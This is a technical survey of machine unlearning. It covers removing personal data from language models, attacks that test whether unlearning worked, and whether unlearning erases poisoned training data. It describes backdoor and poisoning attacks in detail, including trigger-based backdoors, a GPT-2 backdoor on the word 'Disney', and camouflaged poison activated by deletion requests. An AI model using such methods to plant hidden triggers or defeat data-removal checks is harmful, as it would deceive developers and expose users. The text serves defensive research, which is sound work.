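Unlearning gets its best results in tests where the attacker can only ask the model questions. In *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) built the UnlearnPII benchmark from the details of 225 invented people, such as their telephone numbers, bank accounts and illnesses. They trained two Llama models, with seven and eight billion weights, to memorise the details.

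Their own method, PERMUtok, replaces tokens in the person's name with unrelated ones and compares the model's predictions before and after. If the model predicts 0678 after "Einar Svenson's phone number is" but not after the same words with a garbled name, the prediction depends on the name. Fine-tuning then makes such predictions less likely. Replacing more of the name's tokens worked better. On the Llama 3.1 model, the share of direct and reworded questions that drew out a detail the model was meant to forget fell from 20% at the weakest settings to less than 1% at the strongest.

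The benchmark also includes indirect questions. Some give one detail and ask for another, some give a detail and ask whose it is, and others supply only a first name or begin with unrelated web text. The benchmark tests only prompts, so it does not cover further training, compression or inspection of the model's probabilities. In the Enron experiment, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO also leaked less than 1% under direct questions, but further training then recovered more than half of the details. Parii and colleagues warn that an absence of leakage on their benchmark does not establish compliance with the GDPR.

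*UnPII* (2026) describes a method that unlearns riskier details, such as identity numbers, more forcefully than less sensitive ones. On synthetic personal data, the method beat gradient ascent, NPO and DPO on a combined score for forgetting, usefulness and generalisation.

Such methods offer real protection when a chatbot's users can only type questions. Parii and colleagues argue that prompting is probably the most common attack, because any anonymous user can attempt it. If a company's chatbot used to leak one in five telephone numbers and now leaks fewer than one in a hundred, the people concerned are better off, even if the numbers are still in the weights. The protection weakens if the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, and it may disappear if the weights become public.

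### Testing the most exposed records

A low true-positive rate over a whole forget set can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a company unlearns 1,000 records, and an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% identifies 10 of the 20 most unusual ones but does no better than chance on the other 980. It will identify about 10 of those 980, so its true-positive rate over all 1,000 records is about 2%, even though the rate for the unusual records is 50%.

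Naderloui, Yan and colleagues test the most exposed records one by one in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security, 2025). Their method, RULI, adapts LiRA to unlearning.

1. Choose records that models memorise strongly, and mix them with ordinary ones in the forget set.
2. Train many shadow models, and apply the unlearning method to them. Some of the models train on a given record and then unlearn it, while others never see it and unlearn only other records.
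3. Compare the confidence of the two groups on that record.
4. Query the real unlearned model and decide which group it resembles more.

After unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, the attack found at least 20% of the targeted records in two image collections and up to 54% of short text sequences from Wikipedia, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a record was equally likely to have been in the training data or not, being flagged by an attack with the 54% detection rate raises the chance that it was to 98%. The attacker needs access only to the final model's outputs, but must also know the unlearning method and train shadow models, which is rarely feasible for a leading language model.

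RULI also measures whether the unlearned model's output for a record matches a retrained model's. This is separate from whether the record leaks. For example, unlearning may change the model's confidence on a whole class of photographs, including some it never trained on. Its confidence on a given photograph then differs from a retrained model's, but the difference doesn't reveal whether that photograph was in the training data. Most of the methods Naderloui and colleagues tested did not closely match retraining.

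The strongly memorised records leaked more when the developer unlearned them together with ordinary ones than when it unlearned them alone. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients across a batch weakens the updates for the records that need the strongest ones. If so, a company that handles deletion requests in batches to save computation may give the least protection to customers with the most unusual records.

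A test that reports an average can also miss a change entirely. On the Enron emails, Chen and colleagues tried a common membership test for language models, which ranked members above non-members 43.6% of the time before unlearning and 42.4% afterwards. Both figures are below the 50% expected by chance. The test detected neither the original leak of the addresses nor that direct questions had stopped revealing them.

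### Suppression and removal

A model that does not output an address may no longer contain it, or may still contain it but be unlikely to output it. The Enron experiment suggests the second. Gradient ascent on a fifth of the records was just as effective at stopping the model from revealing the other four-fifths, and further training restored both groups at nearly the same rate. If the method had removed individual addresses, those outside the forget set should have survived. It seems instead to have trained the model not to output addresses of that kind. This helps a developer who can't find every private record, but further training can reverse it.

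Matching the behaviour of a retrained model does not prove removal either. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment with small models trained from scratch. Researchers trained a model that had learned certain material to imitate one that never had, until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the same teacher. When trained further on the material, the first model quickly recovered the lost ability, whereas the randomly initialised network learned it as slowly as the teacher did.

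The two imitators gave the same answers and differed only in what their weights had once contained. The speed of relearning is therefore evidence about removal that we cannot get from ordinary questions. The experiment also suggests that copying the suppressed model's behaviour into a fresh network is a better way to unlearn, but for a large language model this would take much of the computation that unlearning is supposed to save.

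Researchers can also look for a fact inside the model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) compare a model that learned the fact, one that never learned it and one that has unlearned it. Suppose the fact is that an author's father was a florist. They run the same sentence through all three models and copy one layer's representation from the model that never learned the fact into the model that did. If "florist" becomes much less likely, that layer normally carries the fact. They then copy in the same layer's representation from the unlearned model instead. If "florist" stays likely, the unlearned model still encodes the fact at that layer, even if it never outputs the word.

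Repeating this for every layer gives a score from 0 (the fact is intact) to 1 (it is as absent as after retraining). As a check, they scored models trained without part of the forget set. A Llama model with one billion weights, trained without half of the set, scored 0.496. The score was also better than 19 other measures, including several based on the text that models produce, at distinguishing models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not.

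This test requires a retrained model for comparison, which developers of large models seldom have, and Lee and colleagues validated it mainly on TOFU. A low score shows that a fact remains in the model's representations, but does not measure how easily an attacker could extract it.

A developer who cannot afford to retrain could still get some of this evidence from canaries. The developer would invent several hundred people with random telephone numbers, put half of them in the training data, and later unlearn that half along with the real requests. Testers would try to recover both sets of numbers by asking questions, training the model further, compressing it and inspecting its probabilities. If they recovered the unlearned numbers more often than the numbers left out of training, the method would have left information behind. If they recovered both equally rarely, removal would be more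 plausible, at least for numbers that appear as often as the canaries did and against the attacks the testers tried.

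## Whether unlearning removes the effects of poisoned data

A developer who finds poisoned records in a model's training data could also use unlearning to repair the model. If an unlearning method leaves the model nearly identical to one retrained without the forget set, then unlearning the poison should remove its effects. This assumes that the method matches retraining and that the developer has found all the poison, and experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

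### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested how well unlearning works when the developer knows every poisoned record. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned about 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data in four ways:

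- Indiscriminate poison lowers the model's accuracy in general. They altered 750 to 1,250 images, with no limit on how strange the images could look.
- Targeted poison makes the model misclassify one chosen image. They used an attack called Witches' Brew, which changes training images almost invisibly and leaves their labels correct.
- Backdoor poison makes the model misbehave when it sees a trigger. They reversed the labels of the 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney", so that GPT-2 would misjudge new reviews with that word.
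- Gaussian poison is random noise added to training records. It does no harm, and its only purpose is to measure whether unlearning has worked.

Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 750 poisoned images. The last column is the share of planted noise patterns that a test can detect at a false-positive rate of 1%, so complete removal would give 1%.

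| Method | Accuracy, indiscriminate poison | Accuracy, Gaussian poison | Gaussian poison detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | – | 2.8% |
| Further training on the retain set | 87.7% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| The same, with noise added to each step | 10.0% | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 88.8% | 2.6% |
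| SCRUB (imitates the old model on the retain set and departs from it on the forget set) | 85.5% | – | – |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent combined with further training) | 10.0% | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.9% | 1.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The eighth method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. It did not remove the Gaussian poison at any setting tested.

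The paper's title overstates the findings on indiscriminate poison. Further training on the retain set recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and 87% with 1,250. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered half the lost accuracy in one case and three-quarters in the other, although they write that it completely fails against this poison.

No method fully removed the effects of the targeted or backdoor attacks. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted poison from the image classifier, but accuracy fell by well over ten percentage points. A method that did well on one task often did badly on another. Further training with added noise worked best against Gaussian poison on images, but it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the developer had found all the poison, similarly concluded that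 success depends heavily on the type of attack and its settings.

### Random noise as a measuring tool

Targeted poison is an unreliable way to test unlearning because the attack often fails even before unlearning, which leaves no effect to remove. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used the Witches' Brew attack, it worked on only about 30% of the images they targeted. They designed Gaussian poison to avoid this problem.

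1. Before training, add random noise to some of the training images and keep a record of the noise added to each one.
2. Train the model, then unlearn the noisy images.
3. For each original image, without the noise, compute the direction in which its pixels would have to change to raise the model's loss fastest.
4. Measure how closely that direction lines up with the noise added to the image.

In symbols, with ξ for the noise, s for its standard deviation and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the score is

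$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

If the noise never influenced the model, g and ξ are unrelated, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model still depends on the noise, the mean moves away from 0.

In one test with 750 noisy images, the mean score was 0.346 away from 0 before unlearning. Further training with added noise reduced this distance to 0.234, removing only about a third of the effect. For noise the model had never seen, the mean was 0.013. A mean over 750 images varies by chance by only about 0.04, so the remaining effect is clearly not due to chance, even though any single image's score is very weak evidence.

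The measurement takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and needs only one trained model, whereas the tests based on LiRA need many shadow models. For text, the tester adds the noise to the token embeddings. The tester must plant the noise before training, as with canaries, and needs the model's weights to compute the gradients.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared their test with the early membership inference attack by Shokri and colleagues, which made most of the unlearning methods look successful. They conclude that standard membership tests can mislead. But Shokri's attack is weak at low false-positive rates even against ordinary models, so a stronger attack might have detected the failures.

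### Why further training leaves the poison in place

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that poison moves the weights much further than ordinary records do, so a method that uses little computation cannot move them all the way back. They tested this by training simple classifiers on features from ResNet-18, with and without a set of 384 records. Leaving out poisoned records changed the weights far more than leaving out the same number of random clean ones.

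The other reason is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not affect. Suppose an attacker's trigger is a white dot in a corner that is black, with a pixel value of 0, in every clean image. In a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the gradient for the corner pixel's weight is always 0 on clean images. Training on clean images therefore never changes that weight, and the backdoor remains.

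In a linear regression experiment on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the change needed to remove the poison was nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data. They conclude that a method must use the poisoned records to find the right direction. Gradient ascent does this, but it can ruin the model. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from models much simpler than those in which unlearning failed.

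*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tries to make gradient ascent safe for models that summarise text. Its method takes at most 50 small steps on the records identified as poisoned, checks the summaries every ten steps, and restores the previous version of the model if their quality falls below 95% of the original. This kept the drop in quality very small, and unlearning about 1,000 records took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The method relies on poisoned records having different losses from clean ones, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

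### When some of the poison is still hidden

In practice, a developer will rarely find all the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named this problem corrective unlearning. The forget set contains only part of the manipulated data, and the aim is to correct the model's behaviour rather than imitate retraining.

Even exact unlearning, which is equivalent to retraining without the deleted data, can fail to remove a backdoor if some of the poisoned data has not been found. A hospital asked to delete a patient's record knows exactly which record to leave out. But if a developer has found only 300 of 500 poisoned images and retrains without them, the new model learns the same backdoor from the other 200.

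Goel and colleagues tested this with BadNet, a simple backdoor by Gu and colleagues. They turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images and gave all 500 the same label. Retraining did not help until they had identified about 80% of the poisoned images, so roughly 100 undetected images among 50,000 were enough to keep the backdoor working. The pattern was similar when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data.

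This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. If an attacker planted 1,000 such documents, and a developer found 700 of them and retrained the model without those, the remaining 300 would still be enough for the attack to work.

Retraining worked better against mislabelling than against triggers. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, each additional batch of wrong labels they found and removed improved the retrained model. Thousands of correct labels outweigh a few remaining wrong ones, but clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns from it.

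### Shrinking the weights that carry the trigger

Of the methods Goel and colleagues tested, only SSD removed the backdoor when they had found just 10% of the poison. It works directly on the weights and does no further training, so the undetected poison has no chance to teach the model the trigger again. For each weight, SSD estimates its importance F to the forget set and its importance R to the training data as a whole. If F is more than α times R, it changes the weight to

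$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\lambda R}{F}\right)$$

where α and λ are settings. With λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important to the known poison as to the rest of the data shrinks to 1/800 of its size. A few weights did have ratios that high for the backdoor. For the swapped labels, the effect was spread over many weights, with no ratio above 200, and SSD failed completely. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points.

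In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) made the method less destructive with two changes. They measured importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so an estimation error is less likely to make the method shrink a useful weight. They also chose α automatically, shrinking more weights until the model gave the attacker's label to a fifth as many of the known poisoned images as before. They did not use accuracy on the remaining training data to decide when to stop, because hidden poison distorts it. If a repaired model correctly classified a poisoned photograph of a ship, this would count as a mistake because the photograph's label is false.

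The table gives their average results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 to 1,000 poisoned images. "Poison healed" is the accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of what retraining without any poison would achieve.

| Method | Poison healed, 10–100% of it found | Change in accuracy (points) | Poison healed, one image found | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |
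| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |

On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining. Schoepf and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet, and against triggers that moved between corners or consisted of faint waves laid over the whole image. But all the triggers were visible patterns added to images. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute SSD's failure in their experiments to more adversarial poison, and Potion may share this weakness because it relies on the same principle as SSD.

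*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The developer fine-tunes the model on a small set of newly made examples with the suspected kind of corruption to see how its weights move, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the developer must know roughly what the trigger looks like. For mislabelled data, *SAP* instead uses a small set of records that appear to have correct labels to suppress what the model learned from the wrong ones.

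### Tracing the poison from one mistake

Developers may notice poisoning only when a deployed model makes a strange mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, start from one such mistake and search for the training records that caused it. They use influence functions, which estimate how much a training record lowered the model's loss on a given answer. With g<sub>test</sub> for the gradient on the misclassified image with its wrong label, g<sub>r</sub> for the gradient on training record r, and H for the curvature of the loss, the estimate is

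$$\text{influence of } r \approx g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_r$$

This score alone is unreliable in large networks, so Li and colleagues measure how it changes when they alter the misclassified image. They give the image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it, then recalculate every record's influence. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence of poisoned records falls sharply. The influence of most clean records changes little or in no consistent direction. They repeat this with several alterations and flag the records whose influence falls nearly every time.

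| Poison | Found, CIFAR-10 | Share of flagged records that were poisoned | Found, CIFAR-100 | Share of flagged records that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

After retraining without the flagged records, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The next-best detection methods achieved this in three. Most of the flagged records were clean. In CIFAR-10, the method found all 500 images with the faint pattern but also discarded about 3,300 clean ones. Accuracy hardly fell, but it might fall further on a dataset with many rare cases.

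A developer can sometimes stop an attack by removing a small part of the poison. In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the right 19.4% of the poison stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% had no effect. Goel and colleagues' 80% threshold is for BadNet, and it assumes that the developer finds a random sample of the poison. It does not apply to other attacks or to methods that find the most influential records. The faint pattern was much harder to remove, because the developer had to delete nearly all of the poisoned images.

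Li and colleagues also tried methods that need less computation than retraining on the flagged records. Further training on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining. SCRUB and SSD removed the poison but lowered accuracy, because they also unlearned the many clean images in the forget set. The result for further training seems to conflict with that of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that it did not remove the effects of the Witches' Brew attack. The two groups trained their models differently, which may explain the disagreement, but neither isolated the cause.

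The method depends on someone noticing a mistake and suspecting that poisoned data caused it. An attacker who uses a secret trigger only once, for something important, may give the developer no warning.

### Poison that a deletion activates

Offering deletion also gives attackers a new opportunity. In *Hidden Poison* (2023), Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attack that stays inactive until the developer honours a deletion request.

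1. The attacker plants poisoned records together with camouflage records that cancel their effect.
2. The developer trains the model, which behaves normally.
3. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage records.
4. The developer does so, and the model now makes the mistake that the attacker wanted.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a simple classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, and a loss of −y·f(x), where y is the label and f(x) the model's output. A poisoned image labelled +1 has a loss of −f(x), and a camouflage copy labelled −1 has a loss of +f(x). The two losses add up to 0 whatever the model's weights are, so training proceeds as if neither image were there. Once the copy is removed by unlearning, the poisoned image takes full effect.

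A developer could easily spot identical images with opposite labels. Di and colleagues therefore also made camouflage from different images with correct labels, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They adjusted the images so that training on them would push the model towards the right answer for the target. On CIFAR-10, they altered 0.6% of the training images as poison and another 0.6% as camouflage. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid its effect at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% of the time for two others. An attacker can also test the attack on their own models first and use only a version that works.

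Di and colleagues give the example of a social network that uses a classifier to block unsuitable images. An attacker could prepare the model to accept one embarrassing picture of a politician, then request the deletion just before an election.

The attack depends on unlearning to remove the camouflage, so better unlearning does not prevent it. Most of the experiments used full retraining, and the attack also worked against one approximate unlearning method. The developer could respond by deleting everything the requester contributed, but an attacker can plant the poison from a different account. The attacker needs some knowledge of the model in order to compute gradients on a similar one.

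### Deletions that force retraining

Other attackers may only want to make deletion take more computation. *Hard to Forget* (2021), by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, describes such an attack on certified removal, in which the developer adjusts a simple classifier and has to retrain it only when the errors from these adjustments grow too large. The attacker plants records that cause unusually large errors when removed, then asks for their deletion, as *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains.

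Suppose an adjustment takes half a second, retraining takes two minutes, and the developer can normally remove 10,000 records before retraining, so the average removal takes 0.51 seconds. If the attacker's records cause errors 100 times as large, the developer has to retrain after every 100 of them, and the average rises to 1.7 seconds. If the errors were 10,000 times as large, the developer would have to retrain after every deletion.

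The privacy certificate remains valid throughout because the developer retrains whenever the errors grow too large. *Hard to Forget* compares the attack to denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a website with requests. The developer can limit the extra work by collecting deletion requests and retraining on a fixed schedule, but people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

### Votes that poison cannot change

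Voting over separate shards, as in SISA and Deep Partition Aggregation, offers some protection even when the developer has found none of the poisoned records. Each poisoned record can change only one vote, so a few cannot change the answer if the winning label is far enough ahead.

Suppose a bank has 20 models trained on 20 shards. For one payment, 14 models vote "fraudulent" and 6 vote "genuine". The bank treats a tie as fraudulent. Each corrupted model can move one vote from "fraudulent" to "genuine", which reduces the lead for "fraudulent" by two.

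| Corrupted models | Fraudulent | Genuine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | Fraudulent |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | Fraudulent |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Fraudulent (by the tie rule) |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | Genuine |

The decision is therefore certain to withstand four added records, whatever they contain. If the vote had been 14 to 6 for "genuine", four corrupted models would produce a tie and change the decision, so the certificate would cover only three. In general, with n<sub>1</sub> votes for the winner and n<sub>2</sub> for the runner-up, the number of added records that cannot change the answer is

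$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The certificate holds only if adding a record does not move other records between shards or change the random choices made in training the other models. The bank can ensure this by computing each record's shard from its content and fixing the random choices in advance. An altered record may then move from one shard to another, which counts as two changes.

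The certificate is most useful against a few poisoned records. If 100 poisoned records are spread at random over 20 shards, they will almost certainly reach at least 19 of them. With 1,000 shards, the same 100 records could change at most 100 votes, so a prediction that leads by more than 200 votes would be safe. But each model would then learn from only a thousandth of the data, or 50 images for CIFAR-10, and would be much less accurate. The certificate also assumes that one poisoned record is enough to control a model's vote. Real attacks usually need more, so the overall prediction may withstand more poisoned records than the certificate guarantees.

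The protection disappears if all 20 models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, because a single backdoor could then change every vote.
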